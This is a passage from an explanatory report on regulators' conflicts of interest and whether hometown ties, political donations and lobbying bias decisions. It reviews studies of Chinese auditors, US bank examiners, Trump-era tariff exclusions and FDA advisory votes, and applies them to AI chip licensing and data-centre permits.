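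When he took office, Burgum agreed to resign from his positions at Arthur but did not agree to sell his interests. The ethics lawyers and professors ProPublica consulted thought this appeared acceptable under section 208. A general policy of encouraging data centres may be too broad to count as a "particular matter", and its effect on one small software company is hard to predict. The conclusion would be different if he personally approved a permit for a company in his portfolio.

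Cynthia Brown of the watchdog group Citizens for Responsibility and Ethics in Washington (CREW) argued that Burgum's support for data centres on federal land creates the appearance of a conflict. Painter said that the Bush administration would have made Burgum recuse himself. The appearance rule's specific triggers are narrower, because they concern matters with named parties. But federal standards of conduct also contain a general instruction to avoid the appearance of breaking ethics rules, and an administration can apply it as strictly as it likes. A spokesperson for the department said that Burgum had met his ethics obligations and that any suggestion that his investments drove his decisions was "completely unsupported".

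The Bureau of Land Management, an agency within the department, handles the permits and is reviewing applications for about 15 data centres and 17 related projects. Its director, Steve Pearce, pledged to sell many of his AI-related shares but not his investment in Titan Development, a property company that has managed land purchases for data centres in the Southwest. Of the ties in this group, Pearce's is the closest to a licensing decision. Section 208 would clearly apply if Titan had an interest in one of the applications, but ProPublica does not report that it has.

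ProPublica also searched its database of financial disclosures from across the administration and found that 380 of Trump's political appointees, or their spouses, owned shares in Nvidia or had other financial ties to it. More than 320 had such ties to Google's parent company, Alphabet, and more than 240 had them to Meta.

These numbers show that ties to AI companies are common, but they are easy to misread. Nvidia is the world's most valuable company, so many people who own shares will own some of it. Some of the 380 may have holdings below the legal limit, and many do work unrelated to AI. A count for Biden's appointees would help show whether this administration is unusual. It does seem to be at the Interior Department. ProPublica found that Trump's appointees there had invested more heavily in the industries they oversee than their predecessors had, and Biden's interior secretary, Deb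 Haaland, had no direct investments in companies the department regulated.

A more useful figure would be how many of the 380 handle chip licences or help choose which companies get early access to new models. Nobody outside the government can work this out for the early-access scheme, because the White House has not named the officials who run it.

### Staff rules in Brussels and London

The European AI Office, which supervises the developers of general-purpose models, is part of the European Commission, so its staff come under the EU's Staff Regulations. Article 11a bars officials from dealing with any matter in which they have a personal interest that could impair their independence, "in particular, family and financial interests". They must report such an interest, and the Commission can then reassign the matter. They also may not keep a stake in a company that deals with the Commission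 if the stake is large enough to impair their independence.

This rule is broader and vaguer than section 208. It doesn't distinguish between named parties and whole industries, and it mentions family and money only as examples, so a strong attachment to a home region could in principle count as a personal interest. Article 11 also forbids staff to take instructions from any government. A French official who assesses a French developer's request to avoid the systemic-risk duties cannot take orders from the French government, but might still want the company to do well. Ordinary staff's declarations are not public, but members of the scientific panel that can alert the Commission to risky models must publish theirs.

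The UK's AI Security Institute is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, and its staff are civil servants. They must declare business interests and shareholdings that they could advance through their official position, and follow the department's instructions on keeping or selling them. The Civil Service Code also requires them to decide each case on its merits, which would rule out favouring a firm from their home town, but it does not require them to declare their home town. The institute tests models by agreement with their developers. It issues no licences and its staff cannot exempt a developer from a rule, but a tie could influence what they choose to test or how they report the results.

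## Do regulators go easier on their home region?

US ethics rules do not require Maria Keller, the imaginary licensing official, to mention that she grew up in an applicant's home town. How much this gap matters depends on how much such ties affect decisions. Economists have studied this mostly in China, where people from the same town often do each other favours. The Chinese state also moves senior officials from post to post, so one place may have a native official for a few years and then an outsider. The main American studies look at a different place-based tie, between a state and the officials who work for it or the politicians who represent it.

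### Auditors and share listings in China

In *Hometown Ties and the Quality of Government Monitoring*, Chu, Fisman and colleagues (2021) studied audits of 277 Chinese prefectures from 2006 to 2016. A prefecture is a city and its surrounding countryside, with up to 15 million people. Each province has a chief auditor, whose department audits the prefectures or supervises the local auditors who do. The audit results include the amount of questionable money found, such as suspicious spending or improper tax breaks for local firms. The researchers traced the birthplaces of all 66 chief auditors and checked whether audits found less questionable money in the chief auditor's home prefecture.

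Places that produce chief auditors might simply be better run. Chu and colleagues therefore compared each prefecture with itself, before and after a change of auditor. In simplified form, their equation is

log(questionable money) = β × hometown auditor + prefecture effect + year effect + controls + error

where "hometown auditor" is 1 in years when the chief auditor came from that prefecture and 0 otherwise. The prefecture effect absorbs anything permanently different about a place. The year effect absorbs national changes, such as the anti-corruption campaign that began in late 2012. The controls cover the auditor's age, education and career, and the prefecture's economy and finances.

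The estimate of β was −0.471. Since the outcome is a logarithm, this means that audits under a hometown auditor found 38 percent less questionable money (1 − e^(−0.471) ≈ 0.38). The standard error implies a range of roughly 17 to 53 percent, so the direction is much more certain than the size. Hometown auditors carried out about as many audits as outsiders but found less in each one.

Less questionable money might also mean less wrongdoing. Officials may behave better if they expect a native auditor to have good local sources. Similarly, Alder, the company from Keller's home town, might keep better stock records if it knew she would hear about any losses. Chu and colleagues call this deterrence, and it is a version of the information channel.

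They tested this by looking at each auditor's first year, when the audits cover spending that officials had planned before they knew who the auditor would be. Appointments are hard to predict because the province's leaders can choose from many candidates and the timing of a vacancy depends on when the previous auditor moves on. If deterrence explained the result, there should be little or no gap in the first year. The estimated gap is about 25 percent in the first year, which is statistically distinguishable from zero, and about 40 percent later. Deterrence may explain some of the increase, but the estimates are too imprecise to distinguish the increase from chance.

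The test of supervision is more convincing. When a prefecture's mayor or party secretary leaves, the law requires an audit under the Organization Department, the party body that decides officials' careers. Its involvement makes leniency harder but doesn't change what the auditor knows about the area. Hometown auditors found about 49 percent less questionable money than outsiders did in ordinary years, and about 25 percent less in years with such a departure. Favouritism would explain why the gap shrank by nearly half, whereas there is no obvious reason deterrence would have this effect.

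Chu and colleagues also examined state-owned companies that the same auditors oversee. If native auditors are more lenient, managers should be less careful under them. When the chief auditor was a native, the companies did more to make their profits look higher, for example by offering discounts to bring sales forward or by cutting research. The increase was about a quarter of the typical variation within a company. However, these practices are in a legal grey area and are only a rough sign of misconduct, and the relationship was weak on a second accounting measure.

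Leniency is therefore the likelier explanation, though the study cannot distinguish corruption from affection for home. The tie is local, since audits found no less in other prefectures of the auditor's home province or in those next to the auditor's birthplace. Whether the auditor came from the same place as the mayor or party secretary also made no difference, so the effect seems to depend on the auditor's tie to the place rather than to its leaders. A disclosure form that asked only for an official's home state could miss such a tie.

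The closest parallel to a licence application is the approval that Chinese companies needed before they could sell shares to the public for the first time. Reviews took so long that the officials in charge sometimes changed midway, so a company might apply under one official and get its decision under another who happened to come from its home region. Qiu, Tian and Wu (2024), in *Politicians’ hometown favouritism and capital resource allocation*, used these changes to study favouritism. Hometown firms were on average 15 percentage points more likely to get approval, and the effect was stronger when the official had a stronger sense of birthplace identity. The researchers concluded that this favouritism distorted the allocation of capital, which should have improved if the officials had been using local knowledge to pick better companies.

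A tie can also leave the decision-maker less informed. In *Political Alignment and the Allocation of Stock Market Resources in China*, Li and Lei (2023) studied the same approvals, using the regulator's stated reasons for rejecting companies. They found that provincial governments hid unfavourable information from the regulator when the mayor of the applicant's city was a political ally. Keller may have the same problem if her former colleague at Alder tells her only the good news.

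### The Sichuan earthquake

*Institutional Weakness and Societal Vulnerability* (Cao 2022) examines whether the leaders of a county came from the same city as their superiors in the prefecture. The study can show what happens when an official has a tie to the person who is supposed to supervise him, but not whether officials favoured particular firms, because it contains no information about the builders.

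The 2008 earthquake in Sichuan province killed more than 87,000 people, most of them in collapsing buildings. Cao matched damage reports with county histories for 1,065 schools, hospitals, factories, government headquarters and other public buildings, built in 37 counties from 1978 to 2007. Cao also looked up who ran the county and the prefecture the year each was built. About 16 percent were built in years when at least one of the county's top two officials shared a home city with one of the prefecture's top two.

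Cao compared buildings within the same county, allowing for their type and year of construction. The predicted probability of partial or full collapse was 15.7 percent for buildings from years without a tie and 28.7 percent for those from years with one, an increase of 83 percent.

Buildings from the years just before a tie began were no weaker than others, and the difference faded after the tie ended, which suggests that counties with tied officials were not simply riskier places to build. Cao also looked at county officials who shared a home city with a leader in a neighbouring prefecture, who had no authority over them. Buildings put up under these officials did about as well as those put up under officials with no tie, so the difference seems to come from ties to an official's own supervisor.

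The sample is not random, because it includes only buildings mentioned in both the damage reports and the county histories. Fewer than a fifth of the buildings in the histories also appear in the reports, though Cao found no sign that ties affected which ones did. Auditors decide what goes into their own reports, but an earthquake measures the result independently because nobody in a county government could influence how hard the ground shook.

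The pattern of damage suggests that officials had failed to enforce the building code, because the effect was concentrated where the shaking was about as strong as the code required buildings to withstand. Schools and hospitals accounted for most of the effect. Officials were apparently able to enforce the code when they had a reason to, since government headquarters, where they worked, showed no such weakness, and the effect was smaller or absent where private donors or investors had helped pay for the building.

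In chip licensing, the equivalent would be a tie between Keller and the under secretary who hears appeals against her decisions. Keller might have no tie to any applicant and still do careless work because she expects the under secretary to protect her. A search for ties between officials and companies would miss this problem.

### Supervisors who depend on the local economy

American state officials are tied to a place by their job, wherever they were born. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2013) measured how this affects bank supervision. Banks with a state charter have both a state and a federal supervisor. Since the mid-1990s, the two have taken turns examining most of these banks, every 12 or 18 months depending on the bank's size. The schedule is fixed in advance, so a bank cannot choose the easier examiner, and federal examiners do not come only when something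 is wrong.

Each examination ends with a rating from 1 (sound) to 5 that covers capital, asset quality, management, earnings, liquidity and sensitivity to market risk. Agarwal and colleagues compared the ratings that state and federal examiners gave the same banks between 1996 and 2010. If both applied the same standard, each should have made about half of the downgrades. Federal examiners made 62 percent of them, and 69 percent of downgrades to 3 or worse. State examiners made 55 percent of the upgrades. The average bank's rating therefore worsened after a federal examination and partly recovered after the next state one. The gap was largest for management, the component that probably leaves most to an examiner's judgement.

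The gap between state and federal ratings was larger in states where more banks failed and where banks had more trouble repaying their bailout money after the 2008 crisis. The failures are evidence that state examiners were too lenient, rather than that federal examiners were too harsh, although a comparison between states cannot prove that leniency caused them. Banks whose state and federal ratings had differed more in the past were also more likely to become "problem banks", with a rating of 4 or 5, but this is weaker evidence because the outcome is itself a rating and so not fully independent.

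Of the explanations for the leniency that Agarwal and colleagues compared, the strongest was concern for the local economy. The gap between state and federal examiners was around 50 percent wider when a state's unemployment rate was one standard deviation higher, and around 20 percent wider when its house price growth was one standard deviation lower. Closing or restricting a bank reduces local jobs and lending, and state officials seem to have been least willing to do it in a recession, when weak banks are most dangerous. Some states also lacked resources. States that spent more of their budgets on training, or had more experienced examiners, were closer to the federal standard.

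They found no support for the revolving-door theory, that examiners go easy on banks they hope to work for. Using online CVs, they estimated how many of each state's examiners later found jobs in finance. Examiners in states with more such moves were stricter, the opposite of what the theory predicts. The number of corruption convictions in a state was unrelated to leniency.

This is good evidence against the simplest version of the theory, but it does not settle the question, because an examiner can hope for a job and never get it. Agarwal and colleagues also treated moves into finance as a sign of ability, and examiners' ability could hide some effect of their ambition. State supervisors were more lenient towards larger banks, which pay them higher fees because the fees are proportional to assets. The researchers noted that this leniency could reflect the fees, the greater number of local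 jobs at stake or the difficulty of understanding a large bank.

### Home states in Congress

Members of Congress write the laws that banking and environmental agencies enforce, and their committees oversee those agencies. In *Does Political Influence Distort Banking Regulation?*, Papadimitri, Pasiouras and colleagues examined formal enforcement actions against US commercial banks from 2000 to 2015. Banks were less likely to face one if their headquarters were in the home state of the chair of the Senate or House committee responsible for banking. The result held among banks with similar characteristics and in both crisis and normal years.

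Influence of this kind does not need an explicit request. Martin Gruenberg, who became chairman of the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation in 2012, had worked for years for Senator Paul Sarbanes on the Senate Banking Committee's staff. The effect was stronger for senior chairs, where the financial industry gave more in campaign contributions, and in states with more corruption. It was statistically significant only for single-state banks, whose fortunes are most closely tied to the chair's constituents.

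The study covers many banks, but only about ten people chaired the two committees in those years. Something else about the chairs' states could explain part of the result, and matching similar banks accounts only for differences the researchers could observe.

According to Tulane Freeman School of Business' *New study shows politically connected firms receive preferential treatment from EPA*, Amanda Heitz, Youan Wang and Zigan Wang analysed nearly 40 years of Clean Air Act enforcement by the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). They counted a company as politically connected if it had donated to candidates in close elections. The EPA investigated connected and unconnected companies equally often, and their emissions were similar. But connected companies faced fewer enforcement actions and paid 4.4 percent less in fines.

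Connected companies did even better if they were large employers in the politician's home state or belonged to an industry critical to it. The study therefore suggests that money and place work together, but does not show that a company gains from location alone. A reduction of 4.4 percent is modest, $4,400 on a fine of $100,000, though avoiding an enforcement action altogether could be worth much more.

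### Where natives are stricter

The main evidence in the other direction comes from research on pollution in China. Cai, Pu and colleagues (2025), in *Protecting Lucid Waters and Lush Mountains of Hometown*, found that local-born mayors reduced companies' emissions by about 4.4 percent, apparently by encouraging the worst polluters to install waste-gas treatment equipment and by cutting subsidies. The reduction was larger in heavily polluted cities and under mayors with weaker promotion incentives. The researchers suggest that these mayors knew more about local polluters and cared more about their reputation locally, so the information channel may have led to stricter enforcement.

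Similarly, Li (2025) found in *Local officials' hometown preference and enterprises' environmental investment behavior* that, between 2012 and 2019, heavily polluting publicly listed companies invested more in environmental protection when their city's party secretary was serving in his or her home town.

Company executives show the same preference. *CEO Hometown Preference in Corporate Environmental Policies* reports that plants near the home town of a company's chief executive release about 30 percent less pollution than the same company's other plants. Residents near the cleaner plants were healthier. Evidence from changes of chief executive supports the view that the hometown tie causes the difference in pollution.

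However, local ties do not always lead to cleaner air. Zhu and Zheng (2024), in *Who are the green innovation pacesetters?*, found that Chinese companies with local executives were less likely to face environmental penalties and more likely to receive environmental subsidies. These companies also did less green innovation, and stronger environmental oversight by the local government did not change this. In this study, the executives were the ones with local ties, and their companies benefited from the authorities' tolerance.

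Favouritism also varies with the benefit an official can give. *Hometown favoritism and land allocation* found that Chinese prefectures supplied 5.5 percent more industrial land for each current member of the Communist Party's Central Committee who came from there. *A lack of nostalgia* (Ma, Qi and Liu, 2023) reported no such favouritism in transfers of public money between governments. Formulas determine part of that money, which may leave less room for favours.

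### What separates the two groups

The clearest difference is in who bears the harm. The table leaves out the Sichuan study, because the tie there was between officials.

| Decision | Place-based tie | Who loses from leniency | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audit of a Chinese prefecture | Auditor's birthplace | Taxpayers, mostly without noticing | More lenient |
| Approval to list shares in China | Official's birthplace | Investors across the country | More lenient |
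| Rating of a US bank | State that employs the examiner | Mainly the national deposit insurance fund | More lenient |
| Enforcement against a US bank | Committee chair's home state | Mainly the national deposit insurance fund | More lenient |
| Clean Air Act fines in the US | Home state of a politician who received donations | People who breathe the air | More lenient |
| Control of factory pollution in China | Mayor's birthplace | People who breathe the air | Stricter |

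Whether regulators go easier on their home region seems to depend on where the harm falls and how visible it is. When a bank fails, its own state loses jobs, but a national insurance fund repays the depositors, so a lenient state examiner protects local jobs at other people's expense. A mayor who lets a factory pollute harms his own relatives and neighbours, who can see the smoke and know whom to blame. Misspent money in a prefecture also partly harms the people who live there, but few of them would find out about it, and native auditors were lenient.

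The EPA result does not fit, since dirty air is just as local in the United States as in China. The politician's incentives may explain the difference. A member of Congress gets donations and protects jobs by helping a large employer, while the EPA takes the blame for weak enforcement. The Chinese mayors who did the most about pollution were those least likely to be promoted, and promotion has traditionally depended on economic growth. In *Local favoritism in China's public procurement*, Tang, Wang and Wu (2025) compared winning and losing bidders for government contracts and found a strong preference for local firms. Local leaders' career incentives explained this preference better than corruption or better information about those firms, neither of which explained it well.

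Supervision helps if the supervisor is independent. Supervision by the Organization Department cut the auditors' leniency by nearly half, and federal examiners partly corrected the state examiners. In Sichuan, the superior who should have checked the county's work was also the official with ties to the county.

### Which AI decisions are similar?

State sandboxes are the closest parallel to state bank supervision. Officials in Utah and Texas decide whether to relax rules for companies that may bring jobs to the state, and they have the same reason as state bank examiners to be lenient in a recession. Unlike in bank supervision, federal examiners don't alternate with state officials. But some of the harm would be local. If Doctronic's AI renews the wrong prescription for a patient in Utah, the patient may complain to the same government that approved the test. This could make officials more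 careful, if someone traces the mistake to the AI.

Chip licences are closer to the Chinese share listings. Any gain in sales or jobs goes to particular companies and places. The harm, such as a Chinese military laboratory renting the chips, would affect the whole country and might stay secret for years. That harm would give an official from the company's home region no reason to be stricter. But several departments normally review an application, so a single official with a tie has less power than a Chinese chief auditor. The audit results suggest that shared review would reduce favouritism if the other departments have no tie of their own and look closely at the case.

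It is harder to predict how home-region ties would affect decisions about early access to frontier models. A model that helps hackers could cause harm anywhere, which suggests a risk that officials would be lenient towards their home region. But OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all have their headquarters in the San Francisco Bay Area, so an official from there would have much the same tie to all four and no place-based reason to prefer one of them. The tie could still disadvantage developers elsewhere, as well as the banks, hospitals and software companies in other regions that want to become trusted partners.

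Permits for data centres have more in common with factory pollution, because neighbours notice the noise, the construction and the demand for water and electricity. An official who grew up nearby may hear from them directly and could therefore be stricter than an outsider, unless the project also promises jobs or tax revenue that the official's career depends on.

The strongest results on birthplace come from China, where people have long exchanged favours with others from their home town and the party controls officials' careers. None of the American studies of regulators tested birthplace. They provide good evidence that officials protect the economy of the state they work for, and weaker evidence that regulators go easy on the home states of powerful politicians. Keller works for the federal government and gains nothing professionally if Alder's town prospers, so the American results do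 not show that she would favour Alder, but the Chinese results are a reason to check whether she would.

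## Do money, former jobs and political connections win exemptions?

Companies can create some ties themselves, unlike a tie based on where Maria Keller, the imaginary licensing official, was born. They can give money to the president's party or hire one of her former colleagues as a lobbyist. The best American evidence on whether such ties help win exemptions comes from tariffs, because the government published thousands of applications for relief along with its decisions. Chip licences are confidential, so there is no comparable record for them.

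### Exclusions from the China tariffs

From July 2018, the first Trump administration imposed tariffs on nearly all goods from China. Importers could ask the Office of the US Trade Representative (USTR), the president's trade agency, to exclude a product. These exclusions were regulatory exemptions, and the agency had wide discretion over them. It considered whether the tariff would severely harm US interests, whether the product was available outside China, and whether the product belonged to "Made in China 2025", the Chinese government's plan to dominate high-tech manufacturing. No single criterion was decisive, and companies could not appeal a refusal.

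Fotak, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *The Political Economy of Tariff Exemption Grants*, matched 7,015 applications from publicly traded companies with the companies' political spending. USTR approved 14.6 percent of these applications. American companies cannot give directly to federal candidates, so the researchers counted donations from each company's political action committee, a fund that collects money from managers and employees and passes it on. In simplified form, their model is

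probability of approval = Φ(a + b × Republican contributions + c × Democratic contributions + d × lobbying + controls)

where Φ is a standard statistical function that turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The researchers divided each sum of money by the company's total assets, so that large companies would not look more political merely because they are large. The controls include the company's size and profits, its industry, the type of product and the stated criteria.

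The table gives their estimates. A standard deviation is a measure of how much companies typically differ from one another.

| Feature of the application | Change in the chance of approval |
|---|---|
| One standard deviation more in Republican contributions | +3.94 percentage points |
| One standard deviation more in Democratic contributions | −3.40 points |
| One standard deviation more in lobbying | +2.15 points |
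| Substitute available outside China | −3.3 points |
| Finished product rather than a part | −1.71 points, not clearly different from zero |
| Product on the "Made in China 2025" list | −67.3 points |

An otherwise average applicant's chance of approval would therefore rise from 14.6 to about 18.5 percent with the extra contributions to Republicans, or fall to about 11.2 percent with those to Democrats. Bloomberg's *Donations Improved Odds of Avoiding Trump Tariffs, Study Finds* (2024) put the extra contributions at about $35,000 to Republicans and $4,000 to Democrats. The Democratic sum is much smaller because the companies gave Republicans about four times as much on average, so a small donation to Democrats stood out more.

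The last estimate in the table is far larger than the average approval rate, so it can't describe a typical applicant. It is that large because USTR approved almost no applications for products on the list, and those applications made up 38.6 percent of the sample. If USTR had approved none of them, its approval rate for all other applications would have been about 24 percent, which better indicates how much the criterion mattered. The criterion mattered more than any other factor in the study, and much more than any political one.

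Fotak and colleagues estimated that political spending produced a net increase of 94 approvals, in a total of just over 1,000. The net increase is the number of exclusions that companies won because of their contributions, minus the number that other companies lost because of theirs.

### Why punishment matters

A company that lobbies or donates may get more chances to explain its case. If it then does better, the reason could be the information it gave officials rather than favouritism. This is a serious possibility for lobbying, because the purpose of a lobbying meeting is to give the official information.

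The result for Democratic contributions is much harder to explain this way. Donating to the opposition does not weaken a company's evidence or make its product easier to buy elsewhere. At worst, officials should know no more about that company than about one that gave nothing, and the estimated effect should be close to zero. Instead, the chance of approval fell as Democratic contributions rose. Many legislators wrote to USTR on behalf of particular companies, so help from friendly members of Congress could explain why Republican donors did well, but not why Democratic donors did badly.

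Democratic donors may still have differed from other applicants in some way that also made their requests weaker. Fotak and colleagues used contributions from the 2016 election, about two years before the tariffs. Share prices fell when the government announced the tariffs, which suggests that investors had not expected them, so companies are unlikely to have donated to escape them. The results for contributions also held when the researchers compared companies within the same state, removed Republican states, left out the industries that give most to Republicans, and looked at products for which several companies had applied and received different answers. The result for lobbying, however, was no longer statistically significant when they compared companies within the same state.

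An exclusion applied to every importer of the product, including companies that had given to the other party. This made it a poor way to reward a single supporter, unless that supporter was the main importer. Denying a Democratic donor's application would also have been an unreliable punishment, since the donor could still benefit if a competitor's application succeeded. The statistical pattern remains, but this makes a deliberate policy of rewards and punishments somewhat less plausible. The study also contains no direct evidence that any official looked up an applicant's donations.

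Stephen Vaughn, who oversaw the process as USTR's general counsel, told Bloomberg that the suggestion of partisan bias was "utterly false". Career staff had reviewed the requests, he said, and in March 2022 the Biden administration reinstated or extended most of the exclusions that were due to expire. This is good evidence that many of the approved requests deserved approval. But it is weak evidence about the refused ones, since favouritism could have led officials to reject equally good requests. A better test would compare how often the Biden administration renewed exclusions won by Republican donors and by other companies.

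Investors behaved as if contributions mattered. Fotak and colleagues found that a company's shares rose by about half a percent more than expected around an approval, which was worth roughly $51 million to a typical company in the study. The rise was about 2 percent for companies whose contributions made approval unlikely, but there was no clear rise for those whose contributions made it likely, presumably because investors already expected approval. An extra 3.94 percentage points in the chance of gaining $51 million is worth about $2 million, far more than $35,000 in contributions. The researchers suggest that companies avoid donating more because the other party may win the next election and punish them.

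### The steel and aluminium exemptions

The same administration also put tariffs on steel and aluminium in 2018, but the Commerce Department handled those exemptions, and an inspector general, an internal watchdog, oversaw the process. The department posted applications for public comment, and domestic producers could object. Fotak and colleagues ran a similar analysis on 14,671 of these applications and found that the stated criteria mattered a great deal, but found no relationship between approval and contributions or lobbying.

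The comparison shows that Trump-era exemption programmes did not all follow the same pattern, but it doesn't establish that oversight prevented favouritism, because the two programmes differed in too many other ways. Commerce approved about 89 percent of the matched requests, so a company had little need for political connections. USTR approved about one in seven, which made each approval scarcer and more valuable. The programmes also differed in their products, legal criteria, staff and the strength of organised opposition. Two programmes are too few to separate the effect of an inspector general from the effects of these differences. That would take something like a single programme that gained or lost its inspector general halfway through, while everything else stayed the same.

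The administration ended even the better-supervised system, the steel and aluminium exemption process, in February 2025, according to the Cato Institute's *Tariffs Don’t Drain the Swamp—They Fill It* (2026). In 2026 USTR imposed new tariffs on 60 economies with several hundred pages of exemptions but no process for importers to request one.

This change makes accusations of favouritism harder to check. In NPR's *Trump grants tariff breaks to 'politically connected' companies, Senate Dems say* (2026), Senators Ron Wyden and Chris Van Hollen alleged that a closed-door process gave relief "largely for those with political connections". A White House official, defending Trump's policies in general, had earlier told NPR that companies were benefiting from them whether or not they had a good relationship with the administration. Without a list of companies that asked for relief and were refused,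 nobody can test either statement.

Lists of well-connected companies that succeeded have a related weakness. Common Dreams' *Trump's 'Pay-to-Play' Corruption Driving Up Costs for Working Families, Report Shows* (2026) reports a finding by the campaign group Public Citizen that the administration had cancelled enforcement actions involving at least 205 corporations, nearly half of which had documented ties to Trump or his administration. Large companies often donate and hire well-connected lobbyists, so we can't tell whether that share is unusual without knowing how many of the corporations still facing enforcement had such ties. A list of well-connected companies that had received early access to an AI model would need the same comparison.

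### Votes, and the case for information

A place can also provide political support through its votes. Lopatin, Mendoza and Westenberg (2024), in *Section 301 and politics*, found that applications from counties with a Republican vote share 10 percentage points higher had a 10 percent higher probability of approval. If this is a relative increase, it would raise the overall approval rate of 12.9 percent to about 14.2 percent. Officials may have been rewarding loyal voters or compensating places that other countries' retaliation had hurt, since China aimed its tariffs at Republican areas. Neither explanation fully accounts for the effect of contributions, which persisted when Fotak and colleagues left out Republican states.

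Other economists think information explains the outcomes in the tariff records. USTR had to judge about 53,000 requests with a small staff and relied heavily on what applicants wrote about their own products, so a good lobbyist might have been useful to the agency as well as to the client.

*The Informational Value of Lobbying in the Tariff Exclusion Process* (Yan 2025) models this idea mathematically. In the model, a company knows how much damage the tariff on its product would do, but the government does not. The company can pay a fixed cost to lobby, which sends the government an imperfect signal about the damage. Because lobbying is expensive, it makes most sense for companies with a strong case. The government then revises its estimate and approves the exemption request if the benefit, weighted by its own political priorities, seems large enough.

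Yan fitted the model to the tariff records and estimated that lobbying had reduced the total welfare loss from the tariffs by about 18 percent. In the model, lobbying helped the government direct relief to the products where the tariff did the most harm, and it raised the approval rate from 4.8 to 7.9 percent. It also led the government to set a lower tariff, about 21 percent instead of 24 percent, because a higher one would have led more companies to pay for lobbyists.

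These figures show what lobbying is worth if its main function is to supply information. Yan's model assumes that it is, so the figures can't confirm it. The model also holds the government's political priorities fixed, which rules out lobbying that buys favours.

USTR approved 22.4 percent of requests from companies that lobbied on the tariffs, compared with 12.9 percent of all requests. Part of this gap arose because lobbying was more common in the first two rounds, when the agency approved about a third of all requests. In the first round, the approval rate for companies that lobbied was about the same as the overall rate (33.1 percent against 32.8). In the much tougher third round, it was almost three times the overall rate (14.1 percent against 4.9). Yan found that lobbying was still associated with approval after allowing for time and industry.

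*Exclusions for Sale?* (Xie 2025) describes a study by the economists Davin Chor, Matthew Grant and Bingjing Li that gets closer to testing the information channel. Applications were between 3.4 and 9.1 percent more likely to succeed if the company lobbied, applied through a representative or received a supportive comment letter. Lobbying on trade helped only after the government had announced the tariffs. Lobbying on other subjects made no difference, although it would also have given a company political connections. USTR also spent longer on applications with these advantages and, when it refused them, was less likely to cite missing evidence.

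This is what one would expect if lobbyists helped companies make a better case. It could also happen if lobbyists got an overworked agency to read their clients' files more carefully. The agency might have helped other applicants just as much if it had read their files with the same care. In that case, the approved requests could all be sound, and smaller companies with equally sound requests would still lose.

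The two interpretations of the tariff records are more compatible than their titles suggest. Lobbying may have worked mainly by informing officials and getting their attention, while contributions may have worked through party loyalty. The evidence for favouritism comes mostly from contributions, especially from the harm to applicants who gave to the opposing party. A check for bias in AI licences should therefore cover how officials treat the administration's opponents as well as its friends.

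The Chor, Grant and Li study also suggests that exemptions can do harm regardless of who gets them. In its model, the government sets a slightly higher tariff, 21.5 percent instead of 20.7, because it can exempt the companies that the tariff hurts most. As a result, the tariffs with exclusions do about 21 percent more damage to welfare than the tariffs without them. An AI regulator that can grant exemptions might similarly write a stricter rule than it otherwise would, and companies without lobbyists would have to follow it.

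### Worker deaths at Chinese companies

The tariff studies measure who got relief, but not whether the relief was a mistake. That is easier to judge in an area where lenient treatment visibly harms people.

Fisman and Wang (2015), in *The Mortality Cost of Political Connections*, studied publicly traded Chinese companies in dangerous industries, such as mining, chemicals and construction, from 2008 to 2013. They called a company connected if a top executive had previously been a mayor or vice-mayor of the city where it was based, or a provincial or central official of at least equal rank. Connected companies had 0.084 worker deaths per 1,000 employees a year, compared with 0.024 at other companies. This comparison is similar to an outcome test.

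Connected companies were larger, and large companies may do more dangerous work, so Fisman and Wang controlled for size, industry, province and state ownership. They found about 0.05 more deaths per 1,000 employees at connected companies, a rate roughly three times that of unconnected ones. They then looked only at companies that gained or lost a connected executive during the period, and compared each company's death rate with and without one. The rate was 0.039 without a connected executive and again about 0.05 higher with one, so it more than doubled.

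The within-company comparison accounts for anything permanent about a company, such as the depth of its mines, but companies might still hire a former official just before they begin something risky. Fisman and Wang used share prices to argue against this. If investors had seen the executive as insurance for a disaster, the company's shares should have held up relatively well after one. Instead, over the next 30 trading days, the shares of connected companies fell by more than 8 percent relative to those of unconnected companies. Connected companies were also more profitable in general, so it is unlikely that former officials were simply bad managers.

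Inspection records also suggest lenient enforcement, though the evidence is weaker. Among companies that changed status, the press reported no major safety violations at connected companies in years without a fatal accident. The rate at unconnected companies was 4.6 percent, but violations were so rare that the difference could be chance. In years with a fatal accident, both rates were around 16 percent. Connections seem to have kept inspectors away before a fatal accident but not to have protected companies after one.

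Several provinces had adopted "no safety, no promotion" rules, which denied promotion to officials who missed their safety targets. In provinces that adopted the rules during the study, the death rate fell by 86 percent at connected companies and 30 percent at others, which almost eliminated the extra risk at connected companies. Officials apparently stopped going easy on former colleagues when they could lose a promotion for it. Similarly, the Chinese auditors were stricter with their home towns under outside supervision.

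Some of the improvement under the promotion rules may have come from misreporting. Fisman and Wang (2017), in *The Distortionary Effects of Incentives in Government*, examined an earlier programme that gave each province a maximum number of accidental deaths. The number of reported deaths changed sharply at exactly that maximum, which suggests that officials had manipulated the figures.

Concealment is less of a problem for the main finding, because connected companies also had more than three times the rate of accidents that killed three or more people, which are difficult to hide. If connected companies found it easier to hide single deaths, the true gap would be wider than the measured one. In a 2013 draft of *The mortality cost of political connections*, Fisman and Wang estimated that the death rate at connected companies was five times that of others, but their 2015 version lowered the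 estimate to two to three times. The result is strong, but no outside team seems to have replicated the study or published a rebuttal.

### Votes on new drugs

In the Chinese study, the company hired someone who used to work in government. Drug approval in the United States offers evidence on experts who advise the government while companies pay them. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) often asks a committee of outside specialists to vote on a new drug. The agency usually follows the vote, though it does not have to. Many members have worked for the company that makes the drug (the sponsor) or for its competitors.

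Lurie, Almeida and colleagues (2006), in *Financial Conflict of Interest Disclosure and Voting Patterns at Food and Drug Administration Drug Advisory Committee Meetings*, studied 221 meetings from 2001 to 2004. At 73 percent of them, at least one member or voting consultant disclosed a conflict of interest, but only about 1 percent of all committee members stepped aside. The researchers found a weak relationship between some types of conflict and how people voted. Excluding the votes of people with conflicts would have made most results less favourable to the drug, but would not have changed the majority at any meeting.

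That study treated quite different ties alike and had limited statistical power. *Revisiting Financial Conflicts of Interest in FDA Advisory Committees* (Pham-Kanter, 2014) used 15 years of records covering 1,379 members and 15,739 votes. This was enough data to separate members with a tie only to the sponsor from those who also had ties to its competitors.

Members with a financial interest only in the sponsor had 1.49 times the odds of voting in its favour as members with no ties. If members with no ties voted for a drug 60 percent of the time, members with that interest would vote for it about 69 percent of the time. Members who sat on an advisory board only for the sponsor had almost five times the odds, which would mean about 88 percent in the same example. But members with ties to both the sponsor and its competitors voted much like those with none.

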